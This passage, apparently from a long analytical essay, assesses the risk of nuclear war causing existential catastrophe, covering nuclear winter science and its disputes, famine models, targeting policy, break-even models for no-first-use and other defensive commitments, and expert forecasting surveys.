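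China's inclusion is the main new feature of that dialogue. Trump told Fox News that Beijing would agree to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's own statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate. The omission may signal that China is more willing to negotiate, or it may mean nothing. A treaty among three countries with such unequal arsenals would take years to write, but Washington and Moscow could resume exchanging data and notifications much sooner, without agreeing on numerical limits.

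## How a nuclear war could become an existential catastrophe

The number of warheads each side can load limits the size of a nuclear war, but humanity's survival would depend more on what those warheads burned. Many steps lie between the explosions and an existential catastrophe, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

| Link in the chain | What the estimates rest on |
|---|---|
| Direct deaths | Measurements from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scaled up with models |
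| City fires | Partial surveys of burnable material, and models of how fire spreads |
| Soot in the stratosphere | Measurements from forest fires, and conflicting models of burning cities |
| Cooling | Climate models, with volcanic eruptions as a partial check |
| Crop failure | Crop models designed for milder changes in climate |
| Famine | Crop results combined with guesses about trade and rationing |
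| Loss of institutions | Historical analogies and guesswork |
| Failure to recover | Guesswork |

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025) is a review of this chain ordered by the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found that uncertainty accumulates from link to link, and that the fires and the human response are among the least understood parts.

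### Explosions and fires

Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues published the best-known famine study in *Nature Food* in 2022. In the largest war they modeled, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit urban targets in the United States, Russia, China and four American allies. The explosions kill 360 million people, about 5 percent of the world's population, so even a war on this scale could threaten humanity's survival only through its indirect effects.

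Present forces also could not easily carry out a scenario this large. The nine nuclear states together deploy about 4,000 warheads, and many of those are presumably meant for military targets. The National Academies think a state would more likely use about half its arsenal, and their largest scenario has 2,000 warheads.

Researchers estimate the soot from the fires by multiplying four quantities:

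soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned.

Errors in the four quantities multiply, so doubling the estimate of each gives 16 times as much soot. Fuel is the easiest of the four to survey. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in rich countries. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) combined satellite and property data for the United States and estimated about 21 tonnes per person. Most of this material is in detached houses spread over a large area, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean greater danger.

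Whether city fires affect the climate at all can depend on how much fuel burns per square metre. At the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues simulated 100 city fires for *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the world did not cool. With 160 kilograms, and fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and dimmed sunlight for about four years.

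Real cities seem to fall between these two cases. An older survey that the National Academies cite put American cities at 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, close to the harmless case. Housing in the Indian city of Kanpur had about 30 kilograms per square metre of floor in the early 1990s, so four-storey blocks covering half the ground would give 60. At 11 tonnes per person, a city would need about 14,500 people per square kilometre to reach 160, the density of a crowded inner city.

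### Why two groups of scientists disagree about the smoke

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, modelled how much soot would rise that high. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produce 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stays below about 12 kilometres, and none of their simulations led to a nuclear winter.

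Earlier studies of the same war assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot were already high in the atmosphere. When the Los Alamos team started from the same assumption, it found similar changes in the climate, so the two groups disagree much more about the fires than about how the climate would respond to the soot.

Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues objected that Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, simulated the fires for only 40 minutes, and ignored the heat released when moisture in rising air condenses, which lifts smoke further. Reisner, Koo and colleagues answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) with new simulations that used more fuel. They argued that their wind was light enough for a firestorm, a blaze that draws in wind from all sides and sends up one huge column of smoke. They also argued that soot able to climb high does so early in the fire.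 They accepted that condensation needed more research and that their simulated fire had never become a firestorm, but they considered firestorms unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

The most damaging criticism of the Los Alamos model is that it leaves out condensation. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found in 2022 that a firestorm's smoke needs the heat released by condensation to reach the stratosphere, so a model without it could hardly have produced a nuclear winter. However, it is unproven that modern cities would burn in firestorms. In 1945, the atomic bombings caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

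Observations have settled only part of the dispute. Australian forest fires in 2019 and 2020 put about 0.9 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, as the nuclear winter models predict. But only 2.5 percent of that smoke was soot, and the largest war scenario involves nearly 7,000 times as much soot. Robock and Zambri (2018) looked for cooling after fires burned 461 square kilometres of Japanese cities in 1945 and detected none, but the records are too uncertain for this to count for or against the theory.

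In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) points out that university scientists usually find severe effects and weapons laboratories usually play them down. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement. The pattern is real but has exceptions, since Livermore's own model produced cooling when the fires were intense enough. Researchers who find severe effects have commitments too. Robock co-wrote the *COMBUST* study, which was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on existential risk.

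The United Nations has appointed 21 experts to produce its first broad study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. They will cover fallout as well as climate and report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Russia, Britain and France voted against the study.

### Cooling, crops and famine

Xia and her colleagues assumed a given amount of soot in the stratosphere, rather than modeling the fires that would produce it, and calculated the effects on climate, crops and fish. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan.

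| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Farmland cools by up to 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than now in the last ice age. Calories from the main crops fall by 7 percent in the smallest case and about 90 percent in the largest.

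The figures in the last column depend heavily on how people behave. Xia and her colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and divert half their animal feed grain to people. Each country then feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could leave 2.5 billion people without food. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none and ate all the feed grain, the same harvest would be enough for everyone.

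Neither extreme is likely, and the study leaves out important factors that could make the outcome worse or better. Shortages of fuel and fertiliser would make harvests worse. Hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms, could save many lives if people scaled them up in time.

The harm may also grow faster than the amount of soot, because thicker soot absorbs more sunlight and rises higher. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, tested smaller amounts of soot in a Canadian climate model. In years 6 to 15 after the war, the world was on average 0.17°C colder with 12 million tonnes and 0.62°C colder with 24 million. If that pattern holds, sparing half the cities would prevent more than half of the lasting cooling.

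Soot also damages the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that a small war would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over a century, far fewer than the famine might kill. Nobody has yet worked out what the extra ultraviolet light would do to crops.

### From famine to extinction or permanent collapse

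In the worst case that Xia and her colleagues studied, about 1.4 billion people could still eat even without international trade. Australia would do relatively well because its wheat copes with the cooling, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. *Extinction of the human species* therefore judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proportionate Deterrence* (2021), by contrast, says some wars carry a "real possibility of an extinction-class event". The first view fits the famine models better, because extinction would require something else to kill the people in places where those models find enough food.

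In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. This figure is his considered judgement, and it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that nuclear war causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.07 percent among forecasters with strong records and 0.55 percent among nuclear specialists.

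In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a researcher in the effective altruism community, calculated a far lower risk of extinction, about six in a trillion per year. It is hard to be that confident about an event nobody has observed. Even a one-in-a-million chance that his model missed something important could easily account for most of the risk.

Modest disagreements about each link can produce very different totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an all-out war this century has a 5 percent chance of happening, that such a war has a 30 percent chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, that such a winter has a 20 percent chance of destroying institutions worldwide, and that humanity then has a 5 percent chance of never recovering. The total risk is about 1 in 6,700. Doubling the last three figures raises it to about 1 in 830, slightly above Ord's estimate.

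The chance of recovery is the hardest of these to estimate. The first industrial societies relied on coal near the surface, and much of that coal is gone. But survivors would have libraries, scrap metal and perhaps working dams, so they would not have to start from nothing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers recovery likely but worries that burning the remaining accessible coal would make recovery harder.

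A collapse could do permanent harm even if humanity recovered. The first country to rebuild might be a dictatorship able to dominate the rest and entrench its values. A poorer and more suspicious world might also handle the next danger badly, whether an engineered pandemic or a second nuclear war. But survivors might instead cooperate more than we do, as many states tried to after 1945. These possibilities are a reason to count some collapses, but not all, as existential even if the survivors rebuild.

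### How targets and warhead numbers change the danger

There is little to burn around a missile silo in open country. Attacking one would mainly produce fallout, because warheads have to explode near the ground to destroy it. In 2001, NRDC, an American environmental group, simulated attacks on Russia's nuclear forces and on its cities. About 1,300 warheads aimed at the forces caused 11 to 17 million casualties, while fewer than 200 aimed at cities caused about 50 million.

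Cutting arsenals to several hundred warheads, as minimum deterrence proposes, would not by itself rule out a global famine. Many of the refineries, power plants and leadership sites that Blair and colleagues would target with 640 warheads are in or near cities, and burning oil produces a lot of soot. In Xia's study, 500 warheads on crowded South Asian cities left 2.5 billion people without food. American and Russian cities are less dense, so burning them might produce much less soot.

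If aiming at cities halved the chance of an all-out war but raised the chance that such a war would cause a severe nuclear winter from 10 to 30 percent, the overall risk of a severe nuclear winter would rise by half. A policy that halves the chance of war reduces this risk only if it less than doubles the chance that a war would cause a severe nuclear winter. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings November 2023* (2023) denies that city targeting would make war less likely, and argues that minimum deterrence would weaken deterrence.

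Counterforce is also dangerous. It gives Russia a reason to launch early, and it would start fires in some cities, because the nuclear targets in Russia include command posts, ports and weapons factories as well as remote silos. Moscow might also fire its surviving weapons at American cities. A state could reduce the risks of early launch and city fires by aiming a small, secure force at isolated military and industrial sites and sparing enemy cities unless its own were attacked. This milder threat might deter less well.

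The risk of nuclear winter might deter an attack. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even a completely successful first strike could ruin the attacker's own climate. Ross says researchers now call this idea "self-assured destruction". It is a strong argument against burning an enemy's cities, but a weaker one against striking remote silos, because that might produce little soot unless the victim retaliated.

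Most of these dangers arise only if a war keeps growing after the first nuclear explosion. Suppose there are five steps between that explosion and an all-out exchange. If leaders have an 80 percent chance of stopping at each step, only about one in 3,000 first uses would end in all-out war. If they have a 30 percent chance, about one in six would. Nobody knows whether the real chance is closer to 80 or 30 percent.

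Stopping a war also requires leaders who are alive and able to reach both their own forces and the enemy. Blair and colleagues' plan includes attacks on the enemy's leadership, which could kill the only people able to order a ceasefire.

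## Estimating how much defensive commitments would lower the risk

A no-first-use pledge gives little protection against a false alarm, and a better warning system is no help to an army that is losing. To compare such policies, we can treat each of the four routes to nuclear war separately and then add them up:

existential risk per year = the sum, over all routes, of (yearly chance of nuclear use × chance that it becomes a large exchange × chance that such an exchange is existential).

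The inputs below are invented. They give a total of about 1 in 1,000 over a century, which matches Toby Ord's estimate.

| Route | Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of a large exchange | Chance that it is existential | Existential risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack | 0.01% | 100% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| Pre-emption in a crisis | 0.05% | 60% | 1% | 3 in a million |
| Escalation of a conventional war | 0.50% | 10% | 1% | 5 in a million |
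| False alarm or accident | 0.02% | 50% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| All routes | 0.58% | | | 10 in a million |

In this example, conventional wars that escalate account for 86 percent of nuclear use but only half of the existential risk. Preventing one case of pre-emption lowers existential risk as much as preventing six cases of escalation, because pre-emption is six times as likely to lead to a large exchange.

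If both sides pledged no first use, and this made escalation 20 percent less likely and pre-emption 10 percent less likely, the total risk would fall from 10 in a million to 8.7. If they instead kept the option of first use but gave up launch on warning and the weapons best suited to a disarming strike, and this made pre-emption 40 percent less likely and false alarms half as dangerous, the total would fall to 8.3. Under these assumptions, the changes in forces lower the risk slightly more, although they don't reduce the risk from escalation, the most common route.

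The routes overlap more than the table shows. A conventional war also creates chances for pre-emption and makes a false alarm more believable, so a change in the number of wars affects several rows at once.

### When extra wars cancel the benefit

Critics of defensive commitments expect them to encourage conventional wars. Let W be the yearly number of conventional wars between nuclear-armed states and q the chance that each one goes nuclear. If a defensive posture cuts q by a fraction a but raises W by a fraction b, the yearly rate of nuclear use changes from Wq to

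W(1 + b) × q(1 − a).

This is lower than before only if (1 + b)(1 − a) is less than 1, which means b must be smaller than a/(1 − a).

| Cut in the chance that a war goes nuclear (a) | Increase in wars that cancels it (b) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Wars would have to increase by a larger percentage than the chance of escalation falls to cancel the benefit, because the extra wars are also less likely to go nuclear. If a posture makes escalation 20 percent less likely but wars 20 percent more common, the risk on this route still falls, though only by 4 percent.

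The rule applies to averages over many possible wars. In the earlier example of the border province, pledges cut the chance of escalation by 90 percent, but the risk still rose because the government would not have attacked without them. The number of wars went from zero to one, which can't be expressed as a finite percentage increase.

Conventional wars also kill people when they don't go nuclear. Suppose that nuclear-armed states fight a conventional war every 20 years on average, that it kills 500,000 people, that one in ten of these wars goes nuclear, and that one in ten of those becomes an exchange that kills a billion. If only nuclear deaths count, 25 percent more wars would cancel out a 20 percent cut in the nuclear risk per war. Counting conventional deaths as well lowers that break-even point to about 23.5 percent. The change is small because the rare large exchange accounts for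 most of the expected deaths.

The posture's effect on how far a nuclear war spreads matters more. If the posture makes a large exchange 10 percent more likely once someone has used a nuclear weapon, the break-even point falls to about 14 percent; if it makes one 10 percent less likely, the break-even point rises to about 39 percent. These figures exclude any added risk from allies building their own bombs.

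Nobody has a good estimate of b, since the historical record is too limited to show even whether nuclear weapons prevent conventional war. But b surely differs between commitments. A possible invader would learn something useful about how a country would respond to a conventional invasion from its no-first-use pledge, but almost nothing from its decision to wait out a nuclear attack before retaliating.

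### What forecasters expect

Without data, researchers have asked people to guess. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the extinction estimates given earlier, 169 participants estimated various risks to humanity, argued about them in teams and revised their answers. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster saw a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median nuclear specialist's estimate was 8 percent.

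Dividing the extinction estimates from the same tournament by these figures suggests that superforecasters gave such a catastrophe about a 2 percent chance of ending in extinction, and specialists about 7 percent. The calculation is crude because it divides one median by another, and only 13 nuclear specialists took part. Still, the two groups differed much more about extinction than about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests they may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

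Two years later the same institute joined Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, to survey 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons that kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two medians are equivalent to roughly 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year.

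Experts considered the rivalry between Russia and NATO the most likely source of a catastrophe, but only by a small margin. The median expert attributed 20 to 25 percent of the risk to it and divided the rest among China and the United States, the Korean peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and other causes. The median expert also saw a 5 percent chance that, before 2030, Russia and the United States would fight a conflict with more than 500 deaths in a year, and thought that such a conflict would triple the risk of catastrophe.

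Williams and colleagues then asked everyone about six policies, telling them to consider only each policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would suggest about relations between governments.

| Policy | Fall in risk, median expert | Fall in risk, median superforecaster | Chance of adoption, median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis communications network for all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
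| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear states | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint rules and a partial moratorium on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban by all nuclear states | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| An end to the US president's sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| A treaty to stop making material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | |

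No first use was not among the six. The survey did ask about it elsewhere, along with several other parts of a defensive strategy.

| Change | Effect on risk, median expert | Effect on risk, median superforecaster | Experts whose answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States has a no-first-use policy by 2030 | None | None | 78 |
| Russia has a no-first-use policy by 2030 | None | None | 49 |
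| The United States ends launch on warning | 20% fall | 3% fall | 16 |
| Russia ends launch on warning | 22% fall | 6% fall | 16 |
| The United States relies less on weapons under 50 kilotons | 6% fall | 5% rise | 16 |
| Russia relies less on weapons under 50 kilotons | 25% fall | 8% fall | 16 |
| A successor to New START | 20% fall | 5% fall | 25 |

The answers weakly support the view that changes in forces reduce the danger more than declarations do. Different groups, often of fewer than 20 people, answered different questions. Also, only the two questions about no first use let participants consider what a pledge would reveal about a government. When nine experts on China and the United States considered an American pledge purely as a policy, five expected no effect and four expected it to reduce risk.

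The experts also disagreed more than a median of "none" suggests. A quarter of those asked about a Russian pledge expected it to be accompanied by a fall in risk of at least 20 percent. The medians don't show whether those who expected no change thought a pledge would do nothing, or thought it would lead to fewer escalations but more wars, with the two effects roughly balancing.

Some of the other estimates look too high. Experts who chose to answer on Russia and NATO attributed a median of 25 percent of the total risk to that rivalry. To cut the total by 22 percent, an end to Russian launch on warning would have to remove nearly all of the risk between Russia and NATO, including the risk of deliberate attack. Perhaps the 16 experts who answered gave Russia a larger share, or expected the change to reduce the risk from other rivalries too. Or they may have estimated the cut in the Russia-NATO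 risk alone, in which case the world's risk would fall by about 5 or 6 percent, close to what the superforecasters said.

Few participants came from Eastern Europe or East Asia, and the survey was only in English. It also closed in August 2024, before Russia loosened its published conditions for nuclear use and before New START expired. Its forecasts of shorter-term events can be checked in 2026 and 2030, but its forecasts of catastrophe run to 2045.

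### Where in a crisis a commitment might help

In a different kind of exercise, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, asked forecasters, nuclear specialists and country experts to follow single crises step by step. They held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 12 to 14 people at each. The participants read four fictional crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would reach each of five further thresholds:

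1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear attack on an American state

Participants' estimates for the last threshold differed enormously. In one crisis with China, the highest was about 100 billion billion times the lowest. Part of the spread comes from multiplying the chances of each step. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of escalation at each of the five steps gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who sees a 1 percent chance gets 1 in 10 billion. But Kwong and colleagues think most of the spread reflects real disagreement about how escalation works. On average, a participant's numbers implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would follow the path that participant considered most likely. Yet for every crisis, participants picked at least five different paths as the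 most likely.

In about two-thirds of cases, participants were fairly optimistic about stopping a nuclear war once it had begun. They thought the war was more likely to end after the adversary's first nuclear use than after an American response, and that it was least likely to spread to an American state. Their optimism is less reassuring because the exercise counted even a nuclear test outside the adversary's own territory as nuclear use, and few participants expected the United States to use a nuclear weapon in response to a test.

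Kwong and colleagues also calculated which steps were most worth preventing. If every path to an attack on an American state ran through a certain step, making that step 1 percent less likely would make the attack 1 percent less likely. Early steps usually count for less because a crisis can skip them. In the median results, the last three steps, from the adversary's alert onwards, were therefore the most worth preventing. When the organisers asked for practical ways to make these steps less likely, participants often struggled to think of any.

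Participants had more evidence to draw on for nuclear alerts. Their estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. A defensive posture might help at this point by reducing fear of a first strike, but it would not prevent every alert. Participants also expected governments to use alerts to frighten an opponent, divide its allies or impress their own citizens, and no American commitment would remove those motives.

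### Hotlines, reviews and limits on escalation

Even a useful commitment may be a poor use of effort if something else would achieve more. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors written in the second year of the war in Ukraine, offers three main tests. Donors should aim to reduce the expected damage from war, which grows faster than the size of the war. They should also favour neglected approaches, where extra money is likely to go further, and seek leverage by influencing the great powers and government policy. According to the guide, philanthropists spent only about $30 million a year on nuclear risk.

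Founders Pledge concludes that donors should prioritize stopping a nuclear war from growing after the first explosion. It considers this work severely neglected, possibly for ideological reasons. The other entries below roughly apply its tests.

| Policy | Effect on the largest wars | Neglected? | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-first-use pledge | Uncertain, because wars may become more common | Less so, after decades of campaigning | A president can adopt it, and the next can drop it |
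| Ending launch on warning | Removes one way to start an all-out war by mistake | Partly | Each state can act alone |
| Crisis communications network | Could help before or during a nuclear war | Partly | Needs rivals to join and to answer |
| Fail-safe reviews | Mostly limited to accidents and false alarms | Partly | Each state can act alone |
| Limiting escalation | Direct, if it works | Yes | Depends on finding measures that work |

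A communications network hardly weakens deterrence, so there is little reason to expect it to cause more wars. Sceptics in the survey by Williams and colleagues pointed out that some governments have ignored existing hotlines and might use a new one to spread false information. In a war, attacks could also cut the connection when leaders needed it.

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear forces and warning systems for ways a fault, a false alarm or a human error could lead to a launch. The United States announced one in 2022. The main doubts about the value of such reviews are that nuclear states already carry out these checks and that accidents are a small part of the danger. The survey gives the second doubt some support. The median participant thought an accidental nuclear explosion would not change the risk of catastrophe, but that a launch in response to a false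 alarm would triple it.

The survey also asked how much a $500 million campaign would raise each policy's chance of adoption. For the crisis network, the median expert's estimate rose from 15 to 25 percent. Multiplying the extra 10 points by a 25 percent fall in risk gives an expected reduction of 2.5 percent. The same calculation gives 3 percent for fail-safe reviews, 2.5 percent for ending American launch on warning and zero for an American no-first-use pledge. The superforecasters' medians give 1.2 percent for the network, 0.3 percent for reviews and zero for ending launch on warning, which they didn't think the money would make more likely.

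Williams and colleagues rightly warn against using their results to judge cost-effectiveness. Their definition of "catastrophe" treats a war that kills 11 million people the same as one that kills 5 billion, but much of the value of preventing nuclear war probably comes from preventing the rare, enormous ones. The comparison is therefore least fair to efforts to keep a nuclear war small, which might save billions of lives without preventing a "catastrophe."

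Limiting escalation also has a break-even point. If preparations to stop a nuclear war early make a large exchange 20 percent less likely after first use, but also make leaders less afraid to use the first weapon, the benefit disappears once first use becomes 25 percent more common. This danger is probably small for a hotline that survives the first explosions, and larger for new low-yield weapons, which officials such as Elbridge Colby also present as a way to manage escalation. In a group of 15 experts, the median expert thought greater American reliance on weapons under 50 kilotons would raise the risk of catastrophe by 25 percent, though the median superforecaster expected no change.

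Founders Pledge recommends that donors spread their money over several approaches because nobody knows which would work best. Governments can also adopt several of these policies at once, since most of them do not conflict. For example, a president could order a fail-safe review and end launch on warning without deciding anything about first use.

### The objection that nobody has the data

All these estimates rest on almost no historical data. A common statistical rule says that if an event has not happened in n years, its yearly chance is probably below 3/n. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the upper limit is about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a catastrophe would be almost certain within a century, but the record is equally compatible with a chance close to zero.

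Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about which past events to count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some started from a rate of zero, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two events in 77 years. Some tried to use near misses instead, but then had to decide which incidents qualified and how close each had come to war. The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias, because forecasters can only work in a civilisation that nuclear war hasn't destroyed. Founders Pledge thinks this bias matters less for wars that most of humanity would survive.

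Experience has done little to correct forecasts of nuclear risk. In 2005, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, which is weak evidence against the estimate because it implied an 80 percent chance of no attack. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the next month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

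Governments already act on estimates of nuclear risk, whether or not they write them down. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson, there was a 50 percent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Kwong and colleagues link this assessment to the diplomatic campaign that followed to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken later said that even a rise in the risk from 5 to 15 percent would be extremely serious, and that this was partly why the United States was reluctant to send long-range weapons. Someone who opposes a no-first-use policy because it would invite aggression is also estimating that the extra wars would outweigh the escalations it prevented.

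That reply shows probabilities are hard to avoid, but not that anyone's estimates are accurate. A precise figure can do harm if a president mistakes it for knowledge. Kwong and colleagues want forecasters to round heavily and intelligence agencies to report the range of individual estimates behind any agreed number. They also suggest leaders ask each adviser how escalation would most likely happen, because two advisers may both say 10 percent but fear different events.

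The break-even rule needs less precision than a forecast, because it only requires judging whether the increase in wars would be above or below the break-even point. An official who expects a no-first-use pledge to make escalation 20 percent less likely, but cannot say whether it would lead to 5 or 50 percent more wars, has no good basis for a decision. The official could be more confident about ending launch on warning, provided enough weapons would survive an attack, since that change would hardly encourage anyone to start a conventional war. Even so, two of the 16 experts asked thought the risk would rise if the United States ended launch on warning.
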